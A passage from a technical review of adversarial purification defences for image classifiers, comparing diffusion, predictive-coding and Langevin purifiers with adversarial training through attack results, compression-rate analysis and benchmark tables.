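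The forgetting explanation has a deeper problem because a useful purifier must preserve the class, and whatever preserves the class through the run may also preserve a perturbation. Hill and colleagues' classifier-only result still holds for perturbations that weren't designed to survive a long run, but the attack by Du and colleagues suggests that for most images other perturbations do survive.

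Ganjidoost and Orchard tested their predictive coding purifier against classifier-only attacks, not end-to-end ones, but what happened to closed-loop control gives some idea of what an end-to-end attack might do. Like predictive coding, closed-loop control adjusts each layer's activity at test time to reduce a reconstruction error. Its designers argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because differentiating through the adjustment was too difficult.

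Croce and colleagues trained their own copy, let the defence compute its corrections, and treated these as constants, so they needed just the gradient of the final pass through the classifier. This only approximates the true gradient, but a 20-step attack reduced accuracy from 34.5 to 9.5 per cent, and a longer one with APGD reduced it to 5.6. The shortcut would not work unchanged on Ganjidoost and Orchard's purifier, which changes the image itself, but an attacker could use checkpointing to compute the true gradient instead.

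### Should the attacker know the random draws?

All these attacks on randomised purifiers assume that the attacker cannot predict the noise. Liu and colleagues dropped this assumption. In their strictest test, the attacker knows every random number the purifier will use. The purifier is then an ordinary deterministic function, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also notes, so the attacker does not need to average over the noise.

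They compared two diffusion purifiers that use a smaller network than DiffPure's. One, based on the DDPM sampler, adds noise to the image at the start and again at each reverse step. The other, based on DDIM, adds noise only at the start. The robust accuracies with known draws are from Hoang and colleagues.

| Purifier | Clean (%) | Unknown draws, ten runs averaged (%) | All draws known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
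| DDPM, noise throughout | 85.94 | 47.27 | 16.8 |
| DDIM, noise only at the start | 88.38 | 42.19 | 4.98 |

When the attacker knew only the initial noise, the DDPM purifier kept a large part of its robustness, but the DDIM purifier lost nearly all of it because it had no other source of randomness. To an attacker who knows the initial noise, it is a fixed pattern added to the image, and the perturbation is still present. The usual explanation, that the noise drowns out the perturbation, therefore can't be right for this attacker. Liu and colleagues conclude that these purifiers mostly use randomness to evade the most effective attack directions and remove perturbations only weakly.

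The researchers also plotted the classifier's loss around the images. The loss rose steeply in the attack direction when the draws were known. The gradient averaged over many draws pointed in a different direction, along which the loss was flatter. Adversarially trained networks tend to have a flat loss in every direction. When the researchers trained the diffusion model on perturbed images, accuracy with known draws rose to 39.16 per cent for DDIM but only to 17.09 per cent for DDPM.

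Defenders reply that a real attacker does not see the random draws. Suppose a purifier has ten equally likely draws, each of which fails on a different perturbation. An attacker who knows the draw always succeeds, while one who doesn't know it succeeds one time in ten. No perturbation changes the label that most draws give, so the robustness of the averaged prediction is real. A low score with known draws therefore does not show that the score with unknown draws is wrong, because the two scores measure resistance to different attackers.

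The reply holds only as long as the random draws stay secret. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn the seed or initial state of the random number generator, though a careful defender can use an unpredictable source. Croce and colleagues also keep the draws secret, but fix the seed in some tests to measure what the randomness contributes. For the defence that restores agreement between views, fixing the seed lowered accuracy only from 58.4 to 56.4 per cent, so that defence depended little on randomness, whereas the diffusion purifiers evidently depend on it heavily.

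Keeping the random draws secret doesn't help much if the system labels each submission from a single run. An attacker whose picture gets the wrong label in only 5 per cent of runs has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 submissions. Averaging many runs removes this weakness, and Du and colleagues treat the average over all possible draws as the classifier an attack must defeat.

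Judged by this target, some attacks are weaker than reported. *DiffAttack* reported an accuracy of 46.88 per cent for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran the attack and labelled each resulting image by an average over 50 runs, accuracy was 61.57 per cent.

Against their own attack, averaging lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 45.69 to 42.75 per cent, although it raised clean accuracy from 89.00 to 93.33 per cent. This is to be expected when an attack succeeds, because averaging makes the system more consistent, including when it is wrong. If a picture gets the right label in 40 per cent of runs and one particular wrong label in the rest, a single run is right 40 per cent of the time, but a majority vote over 50 runs is right only about 6 per cent of the time.

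### Does cost or secrecy stop the attacker?

Thorough attacks take a lot of computation, but that doesn't make them irrelevant, because the attacker only has to run them on the images they want to change, while the defender has to purify every image. Lee and Kim's attack uses 200 steps with 20 runs each, which amounts to 4,000 forward and backward runs through the shortened purifier for a single image. Croce and colleagues suggest that slow inference could become an advantage if it adds even more computation for the attacker.

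*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that the attacker may not need this much computation. In its tests, an attacker computes perturbations on a diffusion purifier that takes only three denoising steps, then submits the perturbed pictures to systems with other purifiers, without getting gradients from those systems or sending them trial queries. The attack takes 40 steps and averages five runs of the purifier at each, so each picture requires 600 denoising steps, computed forwards and backwards. One of the targeted purifiers takes 150 denoising steps to clean a picture, so the whole attack takes only several times as much computation as one use of the defence.

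These perturbations, limited to 4/255 (half the usual limit for CIFAR-10), succeeded on an average of 80.4 per cent of correctly classified images across eight purifiers. Three of the eight were simple methods such as blurring and JPEG compression, so the average does not describe diffusion purifiers alone. The attacker also knew the classifier, an undefended ResNet-50 shared by all eight systems. Even so, hiding the details of the dynamics gave little protection once the attacker had some diffusion purifier on which to develop the attack. Attacks developed on weak purifiers worked poorly against strong ones.

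The paper's explanation is that different purifiers leave the same parts of an image sensitive. The researchers added small random changes to the input and marked every pixel whose purified value still depended on them. The maps looked similar for filters, compression and diffusion, although stronger purifiers left fewer sensitive pixels. An attack that concentrates on the few pixels that one strong purifier leaves sensitive therefore has a good chance of working against another.

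### Testing a purifier without noise

A defender can avoid the dispute over randomness by removing the randomness, as Hoang and colleagues did when they designed their purifier, PurSAMERE. They give the attacker its fixed noise samples, so the measured robustness cannot come from secret draws.

The purifier can move an image no farther than a set radius in $L_2$ distance. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three radii, under attacks of 20 steps at 8/255. The classifier was trained on both original and purified images.

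| Radius | Clean (%) | Classifier-only attack (%) | BPDA with known draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

With 200 attack steps and the largest radius, accuracy on 1,000 images was 67.9 per cent. It was 63.9 per cent for perturbations with an $L_2$ norm up to 1, twice the usual limit. These are the highest figures for any purifier whose attacker knows the draws. Accuracy dropped only slightly between 20 and 200 steps, which suggests that more steps of the same attack would change little.

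A different attack might be more effective against PurSAMERE. The only adaptive attack in these tests is BPDA, with the identity replacing the purifier when gradients are computed. The identity is a poor approximation here because PurSAMERE updates the image at each of 232 noise levels and may move it by an $L_2$ distance of up to 3, while the largest perturbation at 8/255 has an $L_2$ size of 1.74. The rise in accuracy with the radius is also ambiguous, because a larger radius lets the purifier remove more of the perturbation but also makes the attacker's approximation worse.

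BPDA can greatly overstate a purifier's robustness. When Lee and Kim replaced it with gradients through the purifier, robust accuracy fell by 33 points for the score-based purifier of Yoon and colleagues, 35 for DiffPure and 52 for GDMP. Unlike PurSAMERE, all three are randomised, so PurSAMERE may lose less, but nothing in its design rules out a large drop.

Hoang and colleagues compare their result for PurSAMERE with the 42.2 per cent that *ADBM* reports for DiffPure, which they list as a BPDA figure. But two groups had measured about 81 per cent for DiffPure under BPDA, so the 42.2 per cent almost certainly comes from a stronger attack than the one used on PurSAMERE.

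Hoang and colleagues replaced the purifier with the identity when computing gradients because clipping and repeated optimisation make it hard to differentiate. But clipping has a usable derivative almost everywhere, and checkpointing limits the memory needed to differentiate through the repeated updates. Computing the second derivatives of the reconstruction error that each update requires is slow but feasible. Because the purifier is deterministic, an exact attack would need one purification per attack step, compared with 20 for the exact attacks on DiffPure.

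## Does the purified image return to the original?

Robust accuracy counts correct labels, so a purifier can score well without undoing the perturbation. Purifiers are nevertheless often described as restoring the original image. Nie and colleagues wrote that their purified images "match the clean images". *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding* (2024), the longer of Ganjidoost and Orchard's studies, says that predictive coding returns perturbed images to their original form, and Yoon and colleagues describe long Langevin runs as turning attacked images into clean ones.

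Such statements can mean that the purified image is closer to the original, that it is more typical of natural images, or that the classifier labels it correctly. The two-pixel example from the predictive coding section shows that any of these can be true without the others. In that example, natural images have a second pixel of 0, and the classifier is right whenever the pixels add up to less than 2.5. The attacker has changed the original image from $(2,\,0)$ to $(2.3,\,0.5)$. The table shows three possible outputs of a purifier.

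| Image | Distance from the original | Distance from the natural images | Sum and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, (2.3, 0.5) | 0.583 | 0.5 | 2.8, wrong |
| Only nearer, (2.1, 0.5) | 0.510 | 0.5 | 2.6, wrong |
| Only more typical, (2.7, 0) | 0.700 | 0 | 2.7, wrong |
| Only labelled correctly, (1.5, 0.8) | 0.943 | 0.8 | 2.3, right |

In practice, too, a purified image can be close to the original without getting the same label. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, tried to recover the perturbation from an attacked image. They warn that a pure denoiser may match the original's pixels closely and still fail to capture how the perturbation affected classification, so they added a training objective that concerns the class.

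### Diffusion moves the image farther away

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025, since revised), Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 40-step PGD at 8/255, purified them, and measured how far the results were from the originals. One purifier used the DDPM sampler, with 100 steps in each direction, and another used DDIM, which adds noise only at the start. A "reverse-only" version skipped the initial noise and ran the denoising steps on the attacked image.

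They also measured structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images.

| Purifier | $L_2$ distance before | $L_2$ distance after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 | 3.641 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.149 | 3.078 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 | 2.810 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

All three purifiers moved the image further from its original, increasing the $L_2$ distance by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4. With DDPM, the largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 to 0.316. On 200 ImageNet photographs attacked at 4/255, the $L_2$ distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7. Structural similarity also fell, which supports the result because distance alone could mislead. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, changes many values but almost nothing that a person would notice.

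The attack has little effect on how far the purified image ends up from the original. When Yuezhang and Wei replaced the attack with random noise of the same maximum size, purification increased the distance from 1.004 to 3.598, nearly the same as for attacked images. In both cases, the noise added by the purifier first moved the image about 9.0 away, and the reverse process brought it only part of the way back. The purifier's noise destroys fine detail, and the reverse process fills in new detail that fits the picture but differs from the original.

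The purifier did move images closer to the originals when the random changes were larger. A starting distance of 4.015 fell to 3.823, and one of 16.051 fell to 9.307. Diffusion can thus undo part of a large change, but it also introduces an error larger than a standard adversarial perturbation.

### A more typical image is not necessarily a safer one

The claim about typical images has better support. Yuezhang and Wei used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images through the features a neural network computes from them. Purification brought the attacked collection closer to the clean one. However, a better FID did not mean greater robustness. The reverse-only purifier had its best FID, 0.150, with 20 steps, but its accuracy was only 3.5 per cent against an attacker who knew its random draws. With 150 steps, the FID worsened to 0.201 and accuracy rose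 to 43.0 per cent.

Distances in the feature space of CLIP, a network that relates images to their descriptions, also did not explain the robustness. Ten steps of DDPM purification moved attacked images closer to their originals in this space, but accuracy with known draws was 0.1 per cent. After 150 steps the images were farther from their originals than before purification, but accuracy was 35.3 per cent.

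*Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) reports a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10 when the numerical method for simulating diffusion is varied. With a simple method, cutting the steps from 100 to 25 made images generated from pure noise much less realistic (FID rose from 4.2 to 22.4), but robust accuracy fell only from 89.32 to 88.04 per cent. These accuracies are far above those of other diffusion purifiers under thorough attacks, so only the comparison between them is informative. It suggests that a purifier needs much less from its model than an image generator does, probably because it starts from a picture with the right overall content.

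### What the random draws do

Yuezhang and Wei determined what purified images approach, if not their originals, by separating variation due to the incoming image from variation due to the purifier's random draws.

The starting images were scattered around an original at a radius of 1.004. After purification, the results were scattered around their own average at a radius of 3.282 when each purification used new random draws, and 0.241 when they all used the same draws. The directions in which the purifier moved the images had an average correlation of only 0.22 for one image under different draws, compared with 0.93 for different nearby images under the same draws. The draws accounted for about 170 times as much of the variance in the output as the differences between the incoming images.

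The purifier therefore sends a whole neighbourhood of images to nearly the same point, which depends on the draws $r$. Yuezhang and Wei call this the anchor point. It is $P_r(x)$, the purified version of the clean image $x$.

Averaging the purified images across draws would not recover the original either. If purified images are about 3.6 from the original and 3.3 from their own average, then by the Pythagorean theorem the average is roughly 1.5 from the original, still farther than the attacked image was.

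Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows why some noise is necessary. A diffusion model can run both its forward and reverse processes deterministically, but the image then returns exactly to where it started, with any perturbation intact. On MNIST, they kept the noise in the forward process and varied it in the reverse process. Robust accuracy was 90.51 per cent with a deterministic reverse process, 93.36 per cent with three quarters of the usual noise strength, and 92.98 per cent with all of it. In this test, the forward noise was enough for most of the protection, and adding more noise to the reverse process did not always help.

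### Two sources of measured robustness

Yuezhang and Wei use the draws to split a purifier's measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness}=\text{robustness with known draws}+\text{remainder due to randomness}.$$

Like Liu and colleagues, they let the attacker know the draws by fixing the random seeds. On CIFAR-10, the DDPM purifier kept 71.9 per cent accuracy under PGD when the draws varied and 23.7 per cent when they were fixed, so 48 points were due to randomness. Averaging the gradient over 15 runs (EOT) lowered the accuracy with varying draws to 59.3 per cent, which still left about 36 points due to randomness. On ImageNet, where they could run only BPDA, accuracy was 63.7 per cent with varying draws and 29.5 per cent with fixed ones.

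They attribute the remainder to the direction of the attack. The attacker computes a perturbation for one set of draws, but the test uses a different set. Perturbations computed for two different sets had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over runs raised the correlation with the best-informed attack only to 0.17. When Yuezhang and Wei computed perturbations for one fixed set and tested them on another, the purifier kept 77.4 per cent accuracy.

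Only part of the remainder is gradient masking, though they call all of it that. A better attack would remove the part that comes from poor gradient estimates, but the rest is real protection as long as the random draws stay secret. The split does not show how large each part is.

### The spherical-cap model

To explain why a misdirected attack fails, Yuezhang and Wei assume that around a typical image, only movement along a few directions changes the classifier's scores appreciably. Let $u$ be one such direction, with length 1. A perturbation $\delta$ then changes the label if and only if its component along $u$ exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

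$$\delta\cdot u>\gamma .$$

The successful perturbations of length $\varepsilon$ form a spherical cap centred on $u$. A perturbation whose correlation with $u$ is $\rho$ has a component of $\rho\varepsilon$ along $u$, so it succeeds only if $\rho$ exceeds $\gamma/\varepsilon$. The attack with averaged gradients has a correlation of 0.17, so it would succeed only on images whose threshold $\gamma$ is less than 17 per cent of the permitted length $\varepsilon$.

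They tested the model on the bare classifier by gradually turning a perturbation of fixed length from a random direction towards the attack direction, using 1,000 images and 100 random directions for each. The model predicts that the label changes suddenly at the edge of the cap. Accuracy did drop sharply, from 75 to 25 per cent over about a ninth of the turn on average. The drop was more gradual for a minority of images that lay so close to the decision boundary that random perturbations alone often changed their label.

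If the threshold is a third of the permitted length, a cap can contain as many as nine mutually perpendicular successful perturbations. A little random noise will not move an attacked image out of the cap if the image is well inside it, because the noise has only a small component along $u$. This is consistent with Hill and colleagues' experiment, in which ten Langevin steps failed to restore labels. It also limits the simple nudge explanation to perturbations that have barely crossed the boundary.

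The model is only approximate for real attacks. With the purifier in place, attacks did more damage than perturbations of the same correlation and length made by mixing the best direction with a random one. The attacks evidently exploit curvature in the decision boundary, which the model approximates as flat. Yuezhang and Wei also had no attacks with correlations between 0.2 and 1, so the relation is untested over most of its range.

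### Compression predicts the robustness that remains

Robustness with known draws needs a different explanation, and Yuezhang and Wei find it in the shrinking neighbourhood. They define the compression rate as

$$C=\frac{\lVert P_r(x+\delta)-P_r(x)\rVert}{\lVert\delta\rVert},$$

averaged over small random perturbations. A rate of 1 means that the purifier preserves differences between nearby images, and a rate of 0 means that it erases them. The original appears in this formula only as an input. The rate measures how close the purified attacked image comes to the anchor, and the anchor may lie anywhere.

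DDPM has a compression rate of 0.231, so it removes about three quarters of the attacker's perturbation, and one of 8/255 reaches the classifier at about the strength of one of 1.8/255. The purified image is classified correctly if the classifier labels the anchor correctly and tolerates a perturbation of that reduced size there. The attacked image starts about 1.1 from the original and ends about 3.6 from it, but only about 0.25 from the anchor. The classifier still labels 86 per cent of the anchors correctly, because the displacement from original to anchor is largely random and rarely points in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive.

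This gives a way to predict robustness without attacking the purifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large a perturbation the bare classifier tolerates around each anchor, then calculated the share of images whose tolerance exceeded the compressed perturbation.

| Purifier | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy, known draws (%) | Measured accuracy, known draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.231 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
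| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 40.9 | 34.9 |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 10.6 | 10.9 |

The predictions are good, especially for a measurement that uses only random noise. Ranking the purifiers by distance from the original would have given the wrong order, since DDIM keeps images closest to their originals but is the least robust of the three. When the number of steps varied, accuracy again depended on the compression rate in much the same way for all three samplers. With DDPM, going from 10 to 150 steps lowered the rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised accuracy from 0.1 to 35.3 per cent.

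The weak point is the averaging over random perturbations, because an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less than average. This would explain why the reverse-only purifier was six points less robust than predicted. The prediction may also be too high on ImageNet, where it is 42.2 per cent for DDPM sampling, but BPDA with fixed draws had already reduced a diffusion purifier's accuracy to 29.5 per cent. The two systems may not be identical, since their clean accuracies differ (73.6 and 68.5 per cent).

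The same calculation roughly estimates how much restoring the original would add to accuracy. Yuezhang and Wei repeated the prediction using the classifier's tolerances around the originals instead of the anchors, as if the purifier had moved each compressed neighbourhood back to its original position. Predicted accuracy rose from 26.0 to 27.8 per cent for DDPM and from 40.9 to 45.3 per cent for the reverse-only version, and fell slightly for DDIM. Restoration would matter more for unattacked images, because the classifier labels about 95 per cent of the originals correctly.

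Some newer purifiers do try to recover the original image. *ADBM* trains a diffusion model to turn an attacked image with added noise into its clean counterpart. *NAPPure* searches for a probable image that reproduces the input when combined with an estimated perturbation, so clean images tend to stay unchanged. Based on the evidence from the three samplers, these designs should become more robust mainly if they also compress more strongly.

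### Why a learned score compresses

Compression follows from the shape of the score, the direction in which images become more probable. Consider two neighbouring images that both take a small step of size $h$ along the score $s$. If the arrows of $s$ converge, the images end up closer together. For a random displacement in $d$ dimensions, one step multiplies the distance by about

$$1+\frac{h}{d}\,\nabla\!\cdot s,$$

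where the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot s$ is negative if the arrows converge on average.

For Gaussian data, the difference between the perturbed image and the original shrinks fastest along directions in which natural images hardly vary. The same is true of Langevin sampling. Most of a random perturbation lies along these directions, so the purifier removes most of it, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that avoids them.

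Yuezhang and Wei extend this argument to diffusion models. The forward half shrinks all differences equally, to no less than about 90 per cent of their original size, which is too little to protect a classifier. The rest of the shrinkage happens in the reverse half. When they followed a random perturbation through it, the compression was strong at first and then weakened, as their account predicts if the remaining perturbation lies increasingly along directions in which natural images vary. The details differed from the Gaussian calculation, so the learned density has a more complicated shape near real photographs.

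### The sensitivity maps of 2026

Hanrui Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026), the study in which they transferred attacks from one purifier to others. They write that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often smooths or redirects it. They examined eight purifiers: a mean filter, Gaussian noise followed by blurring, JPEG compression, and five diffusion methods including DiffPure.

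Wang and colleagues made five noisy versions of each image by randomly adding or subtracting 16/255 from every colour value. They purified each noisy version and the clean image ten times, averaged the runs, and compared the noisy results with the clean one. A value counted as purified if it never differed from the clean result by more than 2/255. It counted as smoothed if it always differed by more than that in the same direction, even though the input noise had gone both ways. All other values counted as sensitive. Judging the resulting maps by eye, they found that smoothed regions were more extensive than purified ones, but they give no percentages for the three categories.

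The maps are weaker evidence of restoration than the verdict implies, because they don't compare any image with the original. Their reference is the purified clean image (the anchor), averaged over draws. A purifier that moved every image to the same anchor, even one far from the original, would count as having purified every value. The maps therefore test whether compression is complete, and partial compression would fail that test. At a rate of 0.239, which Yuezhang and Wei measured on CIFAR-10 for noise of this size, differences of 16/255 shrink to about 4/255, which is still above the threshold.

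For diffusion purifiers, chance may also have created some of the smoothed regions. All five comparisons use the same reference, so a random error in it shifts all five results in the same direction. In Yuezhang and Wei's ImageNet test, purified images differed from their originals by about 10/255 per colour value. If most of that is random, averaging ten runs leaves an error of about 3/255, which could be large enough to matter. Comparing two purified averages of the same clean image, with no added noise, would show how many values count as smoothed by chance.

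### Hopfield, predictive coding and Langevin purifiers

None of the eight purifiers or three diffusion samplers is an attractor network, so their results apply to attractor networks only to the extent that the dynamics are similar. A purifier restores an image by compressing it towards an anchor that coincides with the original. This makes the systems easier to compare, because each can be described by how strongly it compresses and where its anchor lies.

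When a Hopfield network has stored a picture, the anchor is the original, so compression within the basin restores it. The convolutional memories of Lin and colleagues came close to this. When the network has not stored a photograph, compression may be just as complete, but the anchor is a different picture, perhaps from another class.

A predictive coding purifier lies between these cases. Suppose an attacker changes a slightly unusual clean image in the two-pixel network from $(2,\,0.4)$ to $(2.1,\,0.7)$. A full unclamped run from the settled description sets the second pixel to 0, so the clean image becomes $(2,\,0)$ and the attacked one becomes $(2.1,\,0)$. The distance between them falls from 0.316 to 0.1, a compression rate of about 0.32, but the attacked image is now 0.412 from its original, farther than before. Ganjidoost and Orchard's comparison of directions can't distinguish this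 outcome from restoration. Their purifier runs for a limited time and adds no noise, so its anchors may lie closer to the originals than those of a diffusion model.

Long Langevin runs probably do not restore the original, because a process whose result no longer depends on its starting point can't return to a particular picture. *Stochastic Security as a Performance Metric for Quantum-enhanced Generative AI* (2023) reports that most attacked images regained their original labels after 1,500 Langevin steps, but this doesn't show that the images themselves were restored.

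Compression may not explain these runs either. Because the dynamics in Hill and colleagues' experiments were weakly chaotic, the compression rate for small perturbations would be above 1, the opposite of what Yuezhang and Wei found for diffusion. If that holds for most images, the protection from a long Langevin run has to come from the unpredictability of its random draws, and the run would give little protection against an attacker who knew them. Hill and colleagues did not see chaos in short runs, but those runs gave no significant protection.

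### A measurement that would decide

Measuring three distances with the same random draws would distinguish restoration from compression: from the purified attacked image to the original, from the purified clean image to the original, and between the two purified images. If the purifier restores the image, the first distance is smaller than the perturbation. If it only compresses, the two purified images are close to each other but far from the original. The test should use photographs outside the training set and perturbations computed against the whole system, not random noise.

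Distances alone don't show which effect protects the label. An evaluator who has the clean original can test this by building two artificial images and giving them directly to the classifier:

$$x+\big[P_r(x+\delta)-P_r(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_r(x)+\delta .$$

The left image is the original plus the compressed perturbation, and the right image is the anchor plus the full perturbation. If compression protects the label, the classifier should usually classify the left image correctly and misclassify the right one. If it also classifies the right image correctly, moving the image from the original to the anchor was enough to defeat the attack, and the purifier did not need to remove any of the perturbation.

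## What purification costs, and how it compares with adversarial training

Instead of cleaning attacked images, a defender can train the classifier to label them correctly. This is adversarial training, the standard defence since Mądry and colleagues posed it in 2017 as one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

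The inner maximisation is an attack, usually a few steps of PGD, that searches for the most harmful change to each training image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network labels the changed image correctly. Each adjustment alters which changes fool the network, so the attack must be rerun for every batch. With ten attack steps, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation, but the trained classifier runs at normal speed.

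### The scores to beat

Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), used a variant called TRADES, which separates accuracy from stability:

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big).$$

The left term rewards correct labels on clean images, the right term penalises any change an attack makes to the output probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, their largest network reached 95.76 per cent clean accuracy and 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists slightly higher robust accuracy, 75.28 per cent, for the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, with 93.6 per cent clean accuracy.

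Much of this success comes from diffusion models, which purifiers also use. Wu and colleagues trained on real photographs and 50 million pictures generated by a diffusion model. In a test with a smaller network, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85 per cent with real photographs alone and 73.77 per cent when nine tenths of the training pictures were generated. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16 to 94.40 per cent. Adversarial training can thus benefit from a diffusion model without running it after deployment.

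The training itself takes a lot of compute. The largest network trained for 10,000 epochs on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. At the reported speed, this would have taken about 43 hours if an epoch means 50,000 images, the size of the original training set.

Comparing these scores with those of purifiers requires some care, because the most effective attack is different for each. AutoAttack is strong against adversarially trained networks, because they are usually deterministic and have exact gradients, but it is weaker against randomised purifiers. The table therefore uses AutoAttack for the trained networks and PGD or APGD, with averaged gradients through the whole system, for the purifiers. It leaves out scores that rely on BPDA alone, such as PurSAMERE's 67.9 per cent. All results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

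| Defence | Attack | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, RobustBench leader | AutoAttack | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| Adversarial training, large vision transformer | AutoAttack | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| DiffPure | APGD with EOT | 93.33 | 42.75 |
| ADBM | PGD with EOT | 91.90 | 47.70 |
| AMRM-Pure | PGD with EOT | 92.03 | 50.57 |
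| AMRM-Pure, fine-tuned | PGD with EOT | 93.11 | 62.13 |

The last two rows come from *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Its tests used 512 images, so sampling error alone could move the robust scores by about four points either way. Even so, the best purifier in the table is 13 points behind the best trained network. It comes much closer to a trained network with the same design as its classifier, WideResNet-28-10, but Wu and colleagues list a stronger version of that network at 67.31 per cent.

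Under PGD with EOT, which Dou and colleagues acknowledge is the better test of diffusion defences, their fine-tuned purifier scored lower than adversarial training on all three datasets in the comparison. On CIFAR-100 it scored 29.91 per cent, compared with 35.65 for the best adversarially trained network in their list, and on SVHN 55.90 compared with 61.85. They claim better results than adversarial training because the purifier scored 75.83 per cent under AutoAttack, compared with 63.35 for the adversarially trained WideResNet.

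A similar claim for ImageNet no longer holds. Nguyen and colleagues presented their 44.23 per cent robust accuracy at 4/255 as a record for both purification and adversarial training. The 30 adversarially trained networks in Bunzel's survey average 46.69 per cent under AutoAttack at the same limit, with 73.12 per cent clean accuracy. The ten most robust average 77.94 per cent clean accuracy. Part of the difference comes from the architectures. Half of the designs on the leaderboard reach at least 83.12 per cent clean accuracy when trained normally, which is more than the ResNet-50 classifier used with many purifiers can reach.

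### An existing classifier and an unforeseen attack

Supporters of purification usually emphasise advantages other than the highest score against a known attack. *ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists several: a purifier leaves the classifier unchanged, its training needs no attacked images, and it can resist unanticipated attacks. Purification may be the only option for an organisation that has bought a classifier or can't afford to retrain a large one.

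ZeroPur needs no training. It blurs the image, compares the classifier's internal features for the blurred and unblurred versions, and changes the image to make the two sets of features more alike. After several steps, it changes the image to push its features further in the direction they have moved. This method needs no generative model, but its correction depends on the features of the classifier under attack.

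The claim about unforeseen attacks has the clearest numerical support. The table shows CIFAR-10 figures from *DBLP*. The $L_1$ size of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute changes, so an $L_1$ limit lets an attacker change a few numbers by a lot.

| Defence | Clean (%) | $L_\infty$ (%) | $L_1$ (%) | $L_2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 8.48 | 28.98 |
| DiffPure | 92.50 | 42.20 | 44.30 | 60.80 |
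| ADBM | 91.90 | 47.70 | 49.60 | 63.30 |
| DBLP | 94.8 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 59.4 |

The adversarially trained network is far ahead under the $L_\infty$ attack but loses almost all its robustness under $L_1$. Its training evidently made it robust to many small changes but not to a few large ones. DiffPure's accuracy varies much less. It is highest under the $L_2$ attack, probably because those perturbations are smaller. Dou and colleagues quote the same 60.80 per cent for an $L_2$ limit of 1, while a perturbation within the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 can have an $L_2$ size of 1.74.

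This is good evidence for the purifiers, but it covers only one kind of unforeseen attack, because all three limits restrict the size of the changes to individual numbers. The comparison leaves out smooth changes like those of *DiffBreak*, which can make diffusion purification collapse. A diffusion purifier removes fine, noise-like changes more easily than broad ones, so its design too leaves it unprepared for some attacks. A defender who expects several kinds of perturbation can also include them all in adversarial training, though this usually lowers the accuracy on each somewhat.

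### What the user pays on every image

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel measured this loss by comparing 186 robust networks with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust networks were on average 7.59 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The gap was 8.52 points on ImageNet and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. Even the RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points behind the best ordinary classifier.

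Purifiers do not clearly lose more clean accuracy than adversarially trained models. In DBLP's list, an undefended WideResNet-70-16 classifies 96.36 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and DiffPure lowers this by about four points. The loss grows when the classes are harder to tell apart. On CIFAR-100, Dou and colleagues measured 45.23 per cent clean accuracy for DiffPure with a classifier design that normally reaches about 80 per cent. Their own purifier had a clean accuracy of 70.03 per cent.

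The loss comes from the erased detail. Nguyen and colleagues show a photograph of a panda holding a stick of bamboo, purified at increasing noise levels. With the type of diffusion model that DiffPure uses, the bamboo began to disappear at a noise level of 4, and the panda was unrecognisable at 16. Recognising a panda doesn't require the bamboo, but many tasks depend on details of that size.

The larger difference is in running time. Hill and colleagues' Langevin purifier needed 1,500 steps and lost 11 points of clean accuracy, and the slowest defence that Croce and colleagues tested took 518 times as long as the classifier alone. Purification repeats this extra computation for every image, although most images in ordinary use have not been attacked. Adversarial training does nearly all its extra computation before deployment, so the more images the system processes, the less total computation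 it needs relative to purification.

### Fewer steps, and training against attacks

Nguyen and colleagues cut the process to 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100, a data-centre graphics card. That is about four times as fast as DiffPure, which takes 4.13 seconds in the same test. The 47-fold speedup they advertise is relative to a method that runs its diffusion model eight times per picture and takes 46.98 seconds.

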